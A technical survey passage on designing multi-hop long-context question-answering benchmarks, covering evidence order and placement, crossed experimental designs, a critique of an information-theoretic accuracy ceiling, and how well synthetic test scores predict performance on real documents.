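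Huang and colleagues tested the effect of document order by putting MuSiQue's gold documents in reasoning order (forward) or in reverse (backward). The order made little difference to ordinary models' scores. For example, when answering directly, Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.3% with forward order and 26.8% with backward order, while several other models did slightly better with backward order.

After training on MuSiQue, all eight models scored higher with the documents in forward order, by 2.7 to 8.1 points. The documents in the training texts were in no particular order, so the models hadn't simply copied a pattern from them. A benchmark that uses only forward order may therefore favour trained models over untrained ones.

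Order mattered much more in *Needle Threading* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2024). Its texts consist of pairs of random 32-character strings, and the second string of one pair is the first string of another. The model follows this chain for up to 25 steps and reports the last string. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when the chain ran forward through the text than backward. Memory and wording can't explain this difference, but a preference for the end of the text might explain part of it, because a forward chain also puts the answer later.

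The order of the premises also seems to matter in logic problems. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes work in which models did best when the premises followed the steps of the proof and much worse when they were shuffled.

### Why order might matter

Most chatbots use a decoder, a network that processes each word using the words before it but not the words after it.

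In layout D, the model reads that Marchetti runs Tellmouth College before it reads that Corvo studied there. When it processes the Marchetti sentence, nothing it has read so far connects the college to Corvo, so it can't store that connection with the sentence. In layout A, it has already read about her studies, so it can link Marchetti to "Corvo's college" as it reads the Marchetti sentence.

A model that reads a long text in separate chunks has a more obvious problem, because it must select what to keep from each chunk. *CoEM* (2026) calls evidence "delayed" when it appears in an earlier chunk than the bridge that makes it relevant. In layout D, such a model might discard the Marchetti sentence before reaching the bridge.

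A backward order need not prevent a correct answer, though, if the whole text is available, because a model answering a question at the end can draw on everything before it. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025), a small trained network found the bridge entity in one layer, used it to find the answer in the next, and reached perfect accuracy on its two-hop task.

Written reasoning gives the model another way to recover. Once it has written "Tellmouth College", it can look for the person who runs the college anywhere in the text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* offers a similar explanation for facts learned in training: writing the bridge entity turns the result of one hop into input for the next.

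The measurements support only parts of the left-to-right explanation. When Huang and colleagues changed their trained models so that words in the documents could also draw on later words, accuracy rose for all eight models and the gap between forward and backward order shrank to at most 3.4 points, as the explanation predicts. But Flan-T5, an older kind of model that already reads its input in both directions, also performed better with forward order in most sizes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its training data.

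The claim that written reasoning repairs a bad order has less support. In the same experiments, the gap between forward and backward order for untrained Qwen2.5-7B was 4.1 points with chain of thought and 2.5 points without it. Results from thinking models are more encouraging, but those experiments varied position, not order.

Yu and colleagues suggest repeating the text instead. If layout D appears three times in a row, the model can take the lighthouse fact from the first copy, Corvo's studies from the second and Marchetti's job from the third, which puts them in forward order. In general, *k* copies contain every possible order of *k* facts, but they also make the text *k* times as long. Repetition raised accuracy by up to 70 points on an artificial task with its facts in reverse order.

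Position effects may instead come from the model's architecture. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives mathematically that, even before training, the structure of deep left-to-right networks gives text in the middle less influence on the output. Later training may not fully remove this bias, but the small gaps that Li and colleagues measured suggest that it can remove at least most of the practical effect.

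### How placement can give the answer away

If the last fact is always halfway through the text, a model trained on the benchmark can learn to look there and ignore the earlier hops. Random placement prevents this. A designer can also test for this shortcut by moving the evidence to positions where it never appeared in the training set.

Training data can strongly affect which positions a model handles well. In *LongCrafter* (2026), models trained on one synthetic dataset found evidence almost perfectly at every position. Llama-3.1-8B trained on another dataset fell to about 71% as the evidence moved later, and Qwen2.5-7B trained on a third fell to 40%. Evidence placement may not be the only cause, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

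When evidence stands out in style, as it can in BABILong, a model can spot it anywhere, so the test may show no position effect even if the model would overlook a less conspicuous fact. Tao and colleagues reduce the contrast by adding their facts to existing passages, and they record each fact's exact location. Competing facts also need the same range of positions as gold facts. If the path to Ruth Okafor always came after the path to Marchetti, a model could choose correctly by taking the first college head it found.

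Using one evidence order per hop count makes it impossible to tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from the extra hop or the new order. The 2025 benchmark by Wan and colleagues has this weakness because its out-of-order layouts are fixed.

Fixing one fact and moving the other can create a similar problem. In one version of their NoLiMa test, Banerjee and colleagues kept the main fact in the middle of the text and put the second fact at the start, a third of the way through, two thirds of the way through, or at the end, so the two facts were farthest apart when the second was at the start or end. Their own two-hop test avoids this by placing the two facts at random, independently of each other.

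When hop counts vary, random placement still leaves longer chains with their facts closer together and more often out of order. Two facts placed at random are in forward order half the time, three facts one time in six, and four facts one time in 24. In a 20-sentence text, the average distance from one gold sentence to the next is 7 places with two facts and about 4 with four. The designer therefore has to set the mix of orders and distances separately for each hop count.

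### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every setting of one factor appears with every setting of the others. The pairs below show a small example for the two-hop question "Who runs the college where Ines Corvo studied?" in a text of 20 equally long sentences. The first number in each pair is the position of the sentence about Corvo's studies, and the second is the position of the sentence about Marchetti.

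| | Forward order | Backward order |
|---|---|---|
| Next to each other | (5, 6) and (15, 16) | (6, 5) and (16, 15) |
| Far apart | (5, 16) and (6, 15) | (16, 5) and (15, 6) |

Each question appears in all eight layouts, with the same distractors in the same relative order. The designer can then make three comparisons:

- **Position:** compare (5, 6) with (15, 16), and (6, 5) with (16, 15). Distance and order stay the same.
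- **Order:** compare the two cells in the top row. Each fact moves by only one place.
- **Distance:** compare the two rows. Each fact occupies the same four places equally often in both rows, and each row has as many forward layouts as backward ones.

The distance comparison can still mislead if there is a weakest-link effect, where accuracy depends mostly on the fact in the worst position. Suppose models often overlook facts around position 15 but not around position 5. Half the adjacent layouts avoid the bad area, but every far-apart layout has one fact in it, so distance would appear to lower accuracy. The designer should therefore first check that adjacent facts get similar scores in both areas, and choose other positions if they don't.

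A three-hop question needs more layouts because three facts have six possible orders. In a text of 61 passages, the middle gold passage could be at place 11, 31 or 51, with the other two on either side of it, each 1, 5 or 10 places away. If both are always the same distance from the middle, that makes 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 layouts, or 5,400 prompts per model for 100 questions. A version with fewer prompts gives each question a random selection of layouts, balanced so that every layout is used equally often at each hop count. In the three-hop design, changing the distance still moves the outer facts, so the analysis has to account for each fact's position.

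Some combinations of spacing and position are impossible, since two facts at opposite ends of a text can't both be near the front. *KEEP-Bench* therefore tests only some combinations. Each of its 400 cases has two separate chains of evidence. The chains are either adjacent or about half the text's length apart, and each spacing is tested at three positions and in both orders, which makes 12 arrangements. Two more put the chains at opposite ends, for a total of 14.

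*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) combines four text lengths, ten evidence positions, four levels of distractor similarity and four types of reasoning, with five random versions of each combination, for 3,200 samples. This design can show whether position matters more in longer texts or among harder distractors. For multi-hop questions, though, a single position setting can't separate the effect of the distance between facts from the effect of their order.

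## Controlling hops, distractors and length in one benchmark

In 2025, Wan and colleagues built a benchmark, presented at ICLR 2026, that combines each of four hop counts with each of six text lengths, for 24 combinations. They designed it to support a theory that accuracy has a mathematical upper limit when a model answers a multi-hop question in a single response. Their appendix lists the generator's steps, so we can also check which other settings changed along with hop count and length.

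### How the program makes 7,200 questions

The program first creates 300 chains of four facts, then uses every chain in all 24 cells. A one-hop question needs only the first fact of its chain, a two-hop question needs the first two, and so on. Suppose we extend the lighthouse chain with a fourth fact, that Dov Marchetti was born in Saltmere. The four questions would be:

1. Who designed the Larkspur lighthouse?
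2. At which college did the designer of the Larkspur lighthouse study?
3. Who runs the college where the designer of the Larkspur lighthouse studied?
4. Where was the person born who runs the college where the designer of the Larkspur lighthouse studied?

Reusing the chains is a strength because the first hop of every four-hop question is also a separate one-hop question. MuSiQue's long and short questions don't overlap in this way.

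For each length, the program calculates how many similar distractors and irrelevant sentences to add. It multiplies the number of similar distractors by 1 + 0.6(*h* − 1), where *h* is the number of hops. The table shows where it inserts the gold sentences, with the facts numbered by their place in the chain.

| Hops | Facts in the order they appear | Points in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
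| 2 | 2, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 |

### What Qwen3-14B scored

Wan and colleagues tested two Alibaba models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. These F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are for Qwen3-14B.

| Method and hops | 500 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 1 hop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
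| Chain of thought, 2 hops | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Chain of thought, 3 hops | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Chain of thought, 4 hops | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Direct answering, 1 hop | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Direct answering, 2 hops | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Direct answering, 3 hops | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Direct answering, 4 hops | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

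When the model wrote out its steps, neither more hops nor longer text did much harm alone. It scored 0.98 on four hops in a short text and 0.96 on one hop in the longest text, but only 0.09 on four hops in the longest text. A test that varied only hops in short texts, or only length with one-hop questions, would have shown almost no effect, which is the best argument for crossing the two factors.

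Compounding errors can't explain the drop. At 8,000 tokens, compounding the one-hop error rate over four hops would give a score of about 0.92, but the model scored 0.17.

Direct answering failed much sooner, though the zero scores come from a small 2025 model and aren't a general limit. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Claude Opus 4.5 answered most four-hop questions directly, although it read from tidy tables rather than a text full of distractors.

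Wan and colleagues also tested their own method, InfoQA. It prompts the model for one hop at a time, rewrites the question with each answer filled in, and discards the earlier reasoning. For example, after the model finds Ines Corvo, the next question would be who runs the college where Ines Corvo studied. InfoQA averaged 0.86 on questions of two to four hops, compared with 0.73 for chain of thought. On four-hop questions, it scored 0.93 at 4,000 tokens but only 0.30 at 10,000.

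### Deriving the ceiling

Wan and colleagues attribute the low scores to the limited amount of information that fits in one response. Their argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 0 if only one answer is possible and log₂ *n* if *n* answers are equally likely, so 1,024 equally likely answers give 10 bits.

The derivation takes six steps:

1. Let β be the uncertainty about the right answer for someone who has the question and the text but hasn't seen the model's response. Wan and colleagues call it the information demand.
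2. Let *C* be the entropy of the response, which they call the model's capacity. A response can't remove more uncertainty than its own entropy, so at least β − *C* bits remain after reading it.
3. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain if the response is usually right. If the response is wrong with probability *e* and there are *n* possible answers, the remaining uncertainty is at most *b*(*e*) + *e* log₂(*n* − 1). The term *b*(*e*) is the uncertainty about whether the response is right, and it never exceeds 1 bit. The other term covers the cases where the response is wrong and any of the other *n* − 1 answers could be right.
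4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together gives β − *C* ≤ *b*(*e*) + *e* log₂(*n* − 1).
5. If all *n* answers are equally likely, β = log₂ *n*, which is slightly more than log₂(*n* − 1). Replacing *b*(*e*) with 1 and log₂(*n* − 1) with β gives β − *C* ≤ 1 + *e*β.
6. Accuracy is 1 − *e*, so rearranging gives accuracy ≤ (*C* + 1)/β. Accuracy can't exceed 1 either, so the ceiling is min(1, (*C* + 1)/β).

With 1,024 equally likely answers and a response of 4 bits, for instance, accuracy can't exceed (4 + 1)/10, or 50%.

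Under the formula, the accuracy ceiling falls gradually once β passes *C* + 1, although Wan and colleagues call that point the "Accuracy Cliff". In their illustration, *C* is 200, so the ceiling starts to fall when β passes 201 bits. At 221 bits, 10% further on, the ceiling is still 91%.

### Fitting the ceiling to the scores

The derivation doesn't say how large β is for a given question. Wan and colleagues assume that

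β = β₀ + α*L*γ^(*h*−1)

where *L* is the length in tokens and *h* the number of hops. β₀ is a fixed cost, α is the cost of each token, and γ is the factor by which each extra hop multiplies that cost. This part doesn't come from information theory. It is a guess about how difficulty grows, and the scores have to justify it.

For each prompting method, they searched a grid of 157,500 combinations of α, γ, β₀ and *C* for the curve closest to the 24 scores. For chain of thought with Qwen3-14B, the best combination was α = 0.01, γ = 2.076, β₀ = 0 and *C* = 131. Here is the calculation for two cells:

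- **Two hops, 8,000 tokens.** β = 0.01 × 8,000 × 2.076 = 166.1 bits, and the ceiling is 132/166.1 = 0.79. The observed F1 was also 0.79.
- **Four hops, 4,000 tokens.** β = 0.01 × 4,000 × 2.076³ = 357.9 bits, and the ceiling is 132/357.9 = 0.37. The observed F1 was 0.49.

Qwen3-14B scored above the fitted curve in three of the 24 cells, so the curve isn't a true ceiling. At two hops and 10,000 tokens, for example, the curve gives 0.64 and the model scored 0.76. This happens because the fitting method penalises points above and below the curve equally, so the curve runs through the scores. The fit also treats F1 and accuracy as the same, although F1 gives partial credit and can therefore be higher.

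As a description of the scores, the curve is quite good. Because β₀ is 0, it simplifies to

predicted F1 = min(1, 13,200 / (*L* × 2.076^(*h*−1)))

The predicted score starts to fall at 13,200 tokens for one hop, about 6,400 for two, 3,100 for three and 1,500 for four. Each extra hop roughly halved the length of text the model could handle. This is a useful summary of the model's performance on this test, even if the theory behind it is wrong.

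### Why the theory doesn't explain the fit

The most basic problem is that β is 0 for any sound benchmark question. β is the uncertainty about the answer given the question and the text, and a sound question has only one answer that fits its text. The ceiling is therefore 1 at every length and hop count. A uniqueness check would reject a question with β above 0 as ambiguous.

Wan and colleagues argue that candidates become nearly equally plausible when a text mentions many entities of the right type. But a text that names 50 college heads still states which of them runs Tellmouth College. It may well be right to explain these failures by treating β as a description of a reader who can't take in the whole text, but the proof would have to be redone for such a reader because it uses ordinary entropy, which assumes an ideal one.

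The fitted values are also too large. For four hops at 10,000 tokens, the formula gives a β of about 895 bits. Even if every token were a separate, equally likely candidate answer, the uncertainty would be only log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits.

The fitted capacities, which run from 20 to 178, are also far below the paper's own upper limit for *C*, the number of tokens in the response times log₂ of the vocabulary size. Responses could run to 4,096 tokens, and Qwen3 has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000, or about 17 bits per token, so the limit is around 70,000 bits. This doesn't prove the fitted values wrong, because a response can have much less entropy than the maximum, but it means the known length limit played no part in producing them.

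In the appendix, *C* is the entropy of the response given the question and text. This entropy is 0 if a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, even if that response contains a page of correct reasoning. Wan and colleagues ran most of their tests at a temperature of 0.2, which makes responses fairly predictable. Raising the temperature would increase *C* by making the wording more random, but this is unlikely to help a model answer a four-hop question.

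The scores also cannot determine *C*. If α, β₀ and *C* + 1 all double, every predicted score stays the same, so a capacity of 263 bits with α = 0.02 fits as well as 131 bits with α = 0.01. The search could not choose the larger pair because 0.01 was the highest α in its grid. The fitted β₀ of 0 is also at the edge of the grid, although a negative value would make little sense, and the smallest fitted capacity, 20, is the lowest value in the grid. Wan and colleagues say that chain of thought raises a model's capacity compared with direct answering, but a difference in *C* between two methods cannot be interpreted without taking α into account.

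Two other results are hard to explain by a limit on output. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over five chains of thought, produces five times as many responses as a single chain, but its fitted capacity was the same, about 131 bits. Filler in the prompt improved Gemini 3 Pro's direct answers without giving the model more room in its response.

Output length probably does matter, but the scores aren't evidence for this theory over others, because chain of thought would beat direct answering under any theory in which written steps help.

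### What else changes with the hop count

The multiplier 1 + 0.6(*h* − 1) gives a two-hop question 1.6 times as many similar distractors as a one-hop question of the same length, a three-hop question 2.2 times as many, and a four-hop question 2.8 times as many. If a one-hop text had 50 similar distractors, the four-hop text would have 140. Because the length is fixed, the similar distractors would also take up a larger share of the text. Adding some is sensible because each hop needs its own distractors, but the measured effect of adding hops is then partly an effect of adding distractors.

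The number of similar distractors also depends on length, so the length effect has the same problem. The appendix doesn't give the formula for this number. If the number is proportional to length, we can compare cells that have about the same number of similar distractors.

| Cell | Similar distractors (one hop at 1,000 tokens = 1) | Chain-of-thought F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hop, 10,000 tokens | 10.0 | 0.96 |
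| 4 hops, 4,000 tokens | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| 2 hops, 8,000 tokens | 12.8 | 0.79 |

The four-hop cell has by far the lowest score, even though its text is the shortest and its distractor count is in the middle. So on this assumption, the extra distractors can't fully explain why more hops lowered the score, though they may explain much of it. The fitted γ multiplies demand by about 8.9 between one hop and four. If demand were proportional to the number of similar distractors, they would account for a factor of 2.8, leaving a factor of 3.2 for everything else, or about 1.5 per added hop instead of 2.1.

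InfoQA's scores suggest the same thing. It scored 0.96 on one-hop questions at 10,000 tokens. If it turned each four-hop question into four separate questions of that difficulty, it should have answered about 85% of the four-hop questions correctly, but its F1 on them was 0.30. Either the single hops were harder in the four-hop texts, which have 2.8 times as many similar distractors, or InfoQA made mistakes when it rewrote the questions. Wan and colleagues say that a common source of error is rewriting that drops a detail, such as a date. They also say that the model can fail even on single-hop questions when the text is very long. Asking the one-hop questions about the four-hop texts would show how much the distractors contributed.

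Placement also changes with hop count. Each hop count has a single layout, and as the chain grows, the first fact moves from halfway through the text to four fifths of the way through. The weakest-link effect that Zhang and colleagues describe could therefore also look like a hop effect.

The final relation also changes with the number of hops. In the extended lighthouse example, only four-hop questions ask for a birthplace. If birthplaces were the hardest facts to pick out, four hops would look harder for that reason alone.

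The results column labelled "w/o D." doesn't help separate the effect of hops from that of distractors. In the main text, the label means InfoQA without *decomposition*, so the model works through the whole chain in one response. In an appendix, the label is taken to mean "without distractors", and the effect of extra hops is attributed to noise in the texts. The appendix's reading can't be right, because the column has an F1 of only 0.28 for one-hop questions at 10,000 tokens, while direct answering with all the distractors present scored 0.91. The main text's reading doesn't explain the low score either. A one-hop question has nothing to decompose, so this version should have done about as well as the full InfoQA, which scored 0.96. Something else in the prompt or the program must have lowered the score.

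Wan's repository for *InfoQA* contains the texts, the generator and the fitting scripts, so other researchers can run the missing comparison by removing the multiplier, regenerating the texts and retesting the model.

CRiT-QA ties distractors to hops even more tightly. Yun and colleagues add one false chain per hop, so questions with more hops get more false chains, some of them longer. A false chain that branches off at the first of four hops needs four new facts, one that branches off at the second needs three, and so on. Two-hop questions therefore get up to 3 distractor paragraphs, three-hop questions up to 6, and four-hop questions up to 10. The only other paragraphs are gold ones, so the text also gets longer as the number of hops increases.

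GPT-4o's F1 on CRiT-QA was 52.8 for two hops, 47.9 for three and 36.5 for four. Yun and colleagues say they intended difficulty to rise with chain length, and they attribute the decline to longer chains and accumulating distractors together. This is fine for a test meant only to be hard, but the scores don't separate the effect of an extra hop from that of the added distractors.

### Combining hops with similarity

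Some researchers accept that hop count is a poor measure of difficulty and combine it with a second measure. Two attempts from 2025 use embeddings to measure how similar a question is in meaning to its passages. Both test search systems, which have difficulty finding passages that don't resemble the question.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *MHTS*, generated questions about Dickens's *David Copperfield* and scored their difficulty as

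*D* = *h* − λ*s*

where *h* is the number of pieces of evidence behind the answer and *s* is the average similarity between the question and the supporting passages. They set λ to 1. As a measure of actual difficulty, they used how often GPT-4o preferred the reference answer to one from a simple search system. This win rate had a correlation of 0.93 with hop count alone and 0.99 with *D*.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. Similarity normally lies between 0 and 1, so a four-hop question has a *D* of at least 3 and a three-hop question has a *D* of at most 3. The formula can rank questions within a hop count, but it never puts a three-hop question above a four-hop one. The two correlations also come from different groupings. The hop-count groups had 100 questions each for one to four hops, but only 41 for five and 9 for six, while each *D* group had 90. With only nine questions,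 a group's result can easily depart from the trend by chance.

GPT-4o also judged answers partly on comprehensiveness, and the reference answers drew on up to six passages, compared with three for the search system. The reference answers could therefore win more often because they used more evidence, even if the questions required no harder reasoning. One published example asks how Emily is related to the person beside her on a departing ship, and a single passage says that she was at her uncle's side.

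Lee, Kwon and Jin (2025) separate hop count from search difficulty in *GRADE*. They generated questions of two to five hops from news articles, about 200 per hop count, and divided them into four levels of search difficulty, giving a grid of 16 cells. They define search difficulty as 1 minus the *lowest* similarity between the question and any passage it needs, reasoning that one missed passage breaks the chain.

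Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini on ten retrieved passages per question. On sports news, average accuracy fell from 68% at two hops to 48% at five. For o1-mini, the error rate rose from 24% in the easiest corner of the grid to 57% in the hardest. They emphasise the diagonal between those corners, where the correlation with error was above 0.9 for every model on both sports and health news. But both factors change at each step along a diagonal, so it can't separate their effects. Each correlation also comes from just four points, too few for even 0.94 to be statistically significant. Separating the two factors requires the cells off the diagonal, where error rates didn't always rise with difficulty.

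The axes aren't fully independent either, because the lowest of five similarities tends to be lower than the lowest of two. If similarities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest of two would average 1/3 and the lowest of five 1/6. So a longer chain would usually count as harder to search for, even if its passages were no more obscure.

Gong and colleagues also plot scores with reasoning difficulty on one axis and search difficulty on the other. PhantomWiki's advantage is that a program sets both by choosing the question and the size of the invented world, whereas GRADE can only sort questions by the similarity they happen to have.

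### A fully crossed design

To separate all these factors, the designer can keep the text the same and change only the question. Wan and colleagues start every question at the first fact and stop at different points. It is better to start at different points and stop at the same one. With the extended lighthouse chain, the questions would be:

1. Where was Dov Marchetti born?
2. Where was the head of Tellmouth College born?
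3. Where was the head of the college where Ines Corvo studied born?
4. Where was the head of the college where the designer of the Larkspur lighthouse studied born?

The answer to all four questions is Saltmere, and the same sentence supplies it each time. The gold sentences, distractors and padding are also the same, but the shorter questions can be answered without some of the gold sentences.

The other settings then vary independently:

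| Setting | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hops | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Hard distractors | 12, 24, 48 | 3 |
| Length in tokens | 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 | 3 |
| Order of the gold facts | Forward, backward | 2 |
| Centre of the gold facts | A quarter or three quarters of the way through | 2 |

This makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 cells. For each chain, the program generates 36 versions of the text and pairs each version with four questions.

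One competing path per hop takes ten facts (4 + 3 + 2 + 1), so the full set fits even in the versions with 12 hard distractors. The other 2, 14 or 38 distractors are single facts of the same types. At about 20 tokens per sentence, 48 distractors and four gold facts take up roughly 1,040 tokens, which fits in the shortest text. Random passages fill the rest of each text. The gold facts stay about 200 tokens apart at every length, and the facts in the competing paths appear at the same range of positions and distances.

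The grid also lets a designer hold either the number or the density of hard distractors constant as length changes. If a 2,000-token context has 12 hard distractors, an 8,000-token context needs 12 to keep the number constant, or 48 to keep the density at six per thousand tokens.

Using 300 chains in every cell would take 43,200 prompts per model. A smaller design uses each chain in only six of the 36 texts, chosen so that each length and each distractor count appears twice, and each order and each position three times. Rotating the choice from chain to chain uses all 36 versions equally often. This design needs 300 × 6 × 4 = 7,200 prompts per model, the same number as in the benchmark by Wan and colleagues, although its longer texts make it cost more to run.

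| | Wan and colleagues | Crossed design |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 24 | 144 |
| Questions per cell | 300 | 50 |
| Questions per hop count | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Questions per combination of hops and length | 300 | 600 |

The drawback of this design is that results for single cells are imprecise. With 50 questions and an accuracy near 50%, a cell's margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The important comparisons pool many cells. For example, to test whether extra hops do more harm in long texts, the designer has 600 answers for each combination of hop count and text length, spread evenly over distractor counts, orders and positions. Answers about the same chain aren't independent, so the margins of error for these averages should come from resampling whole chains instead of single answers.

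Questions with different hop counts still differ in how many false paths compete with the correct one. The question about Tellmouth College starts halfway along the chain, so false paths that branch off earlier no longer compete. A longer question has more competing paths because it involves more choices, and those choices are part of what a hop is. The design removes the extra text and distractors and the change of layout that have come with added hops in other tests.

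Before using the scores, the designer should run the uniqueness check on all four questions for each of the 1,800 texts and delete gold facts one at a time to confirm that the model needs each hop. The four questions use 1, 2, 3 and 4 gold facts, so there are ten single deletions per text. Testing these on a random tenth of the texts takes 1,800 extra prompts, and control deletions of the same length take another 1,800.

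## Whether scores on invented text carry over to real documents

A crossed design can measure how much each extra hop or distractor lowers a model's score, but only on program-generated text. Someone choosing a model to read contracts or research papers needs to know whether it would do as well on those documents. Supporters of synthetic tests say the tests isolate one ability and let designers replace questions that leak into training data. Critics say the tests measure skill at artificial puzzles.

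### What invented text makes possible

*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes LongBioBench, a benchmark that hides biographies of fictional people among other fictional biographies. For each person, a program draws six attributes, such as a hobby and a date of birth, and fits them into templates. The questions may ask for one person's hobby, the age difference between two people, or a fact that takes several biographies to work out.

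With 2,000 tokens of text, almost all of the 18 models were nearly perfect on every task except a deliberately hard one. Two models failed the basic questions when given no text. On every task except the hard one, lower scores at 128,000 tokens come from the added text, because the models could answer the same kind of question about a short text. The models also did much better at finding several separate facts than at multi-hop questions, so joining facts was harder for them than finding them. Real documents rarely allow such a specific diagnosis, since a wrong answer could also come from unfamiliar vocabulary or a bad answer key.

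Questions about real facts also go out of date. Gu and colleagues cite ToolQA, a 2023 benchmark that included school mathematics problems because ChatGPT had got them wrong, but newer models may have memorised many of the answers. LongBioBench's program, by contrast, can generate new biographies for every test.

### A perfect score on a puzzle

The critics' best evidence comes from testing the same models on both kinds of text. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored above 90% on Banerjee and colleagues' two-hop test, which uses invented text. The researchers also asked 50 questions that each required two to four facts from real news articles. They supplied every article that contained a needed fact, plus 20 others, for an average of 241,000 characters. GPT-5 scored 86%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 78%.

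On 38 answerable questions about scientific papers, the three models averaged 0.61, 0.59 and 0.66 out of 1. Gemini was the weakest on news and the strongest on papers, but the sample is too small to rank the models reliably. The gap between scores on invented and real text is too large to attribute to sample size. Faulty answer keys may explain some of it, and the invented test used deliberately easy distractors, so these results are stronger evidence against easy synthetic tests than against harder ones.

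Some designers have returned to natural text. *LongBench Pro* (2026) uses only natural documents, in English and Chinese, and sorts its questions by length, difficulty and how much of the text they need. Sorting gives a designer less control than setting these factors directly, because easy and hard questions come from different documents.

### What a wide spread of scores means

REALHOP-LongBench, a harder synthetic test, gives very different results. Tao and colleagues wrote 216 questions about fictional entities and spread the evidence and competing paths through long documents from LongBench v2, producing prompts of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. They tested 16 models three times each at the highest reasoning setting, and average accuracy ranged from 26.1% to 82.6%.

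They also ran a multiple-choice version in the same format as the LongBench v2 questions that served as a source. The gap between the best and worst model was 59.2 points on the new questions and 13.9 on the source questions. The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the models.

| Model | Source questions | New questions, multiple choice | New questions, open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 94.4 | 82.6 |
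| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1 | 75.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.8 | 79.6 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.1 | 50.0 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2 | 38.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 62.5 | 35.2 | 26.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.3 | 49.5 | 26.1 |
| Gap between best and worst of all 16 | 13.9 | 59.2 | 56.5 |

These scores date from September 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. GPT-6 Astra, which can follow ten look-ups without writing out the steps, was not among the 16 models tested.

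A wide spread makes models easier to tell apart. On the source questions, nine of the 16 models scored between 63% and 67%, a range smaller than the margin of error of about six points for a score based on 216 questions. On the new questions, 15 of the 16 models varied by no more than about six points between runs, far less than the 56.5-point spread.

The new questions also depend much more on the text than the source questions do. Deleting a random fifth of the text lowered the accuracy of three models by 11 to 24 points on the new questions, compared with one to two points on the source questions. When those models answered correctly, removing a piece of gold evidence almost always made the answer wrong (a BNR above 96%).

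None of this shows that the ability matters in practice. A test of multiplying ten-digit numbers without written steps might also separate models widely, but it would be little help in choosing one to read a contract. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first on the source questions and twelfth on the new ones, and the two tests can't show which rank better predicts its practical performance. Tao and colleagues point out that the source questions sometimes put an older model above its successor. This suggests noise in the source ranking, although a newer model can be worse at some things. To find out which ranking is the better guide, someone would have to compare both with a third measure, such as expert grades for real research or legal work.

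### How well synthetic scores predict practical ones

The largest comparison of this kind is in *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which covers seven kinds of task, including summarising legal documents, ranking search results and answering questions with citations. The researchers ranked 35 models on synthetic and practical tasks at 128,000 tokens, then measured how well the rankings agreed with Spearman's rank correlation:

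ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. For REALHOP-LongBench with open answers, the squared rank differences between source and new questions add up to 286, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 286) / (16 × 255) = 0.58. (Ties make the formula slightly inexact.)

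No synthetic task in HELMET had an average correlation above 0.8 with the practical tasks. The simplest synthetic task, which hides one sentence in unrelated essays, can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B scored 100% on it and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.3%, but Gemini scored higher on HELMET overall, 62.7 to 47.0.

One problem was that most models scored close to 0 or 100 on that task, which made them hard to rank. Synthetic tasks with misleading sentences near the target predicted practical scores better, and HotpotQA padded with search results did better still. Models can answer many HotpotQA questions without joining facts, so a test can predict practical scores well even if it measures multi-hop reasoning poorly.

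Scores on the practical tasks did not always correlate well with each other either. Scores for citing sources, for example, correlated poorly with those in several other categories, so no single test, synthetic or real, could have predicted them all.

The models HELMET tested are now old, and its synthetic tasks mostly test retrieval of single facts. Later results conflict on how far its finding extends. *CoPE* (2026), which compares ways of extending a model's context window, reports near-perfect scores for every method on two synthetic recall tests up to 64,000 tokens, despite clear gaps between the methods on real tasks. But across 12 models, scores on LongBioBench, a synthetic test, had a correlation of 0.85 with HELMET scores and only 0.56 with scores on RULER, another synthetic test.

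The highest published correlations between scores on synthetic tests and real documents come from *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Its five tests hide small questions in unrelated documents, and a model may have to find several, solve them and combine the answers. Across 11 open models, scores on each test had a correlation between 0.77 and 0.95 with the average score on three real-document benchmarks. The correlations for two synthetic tests from other groups were 0.17 and 0.70.

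Surprisingly, their plain retrieval test best predicted performance on real documents. Unlike HELMET's simplest task, it was still hard, with a top reported score of 74%. The older tests may have been poor predictors more because they were too easy than because they were artificial.

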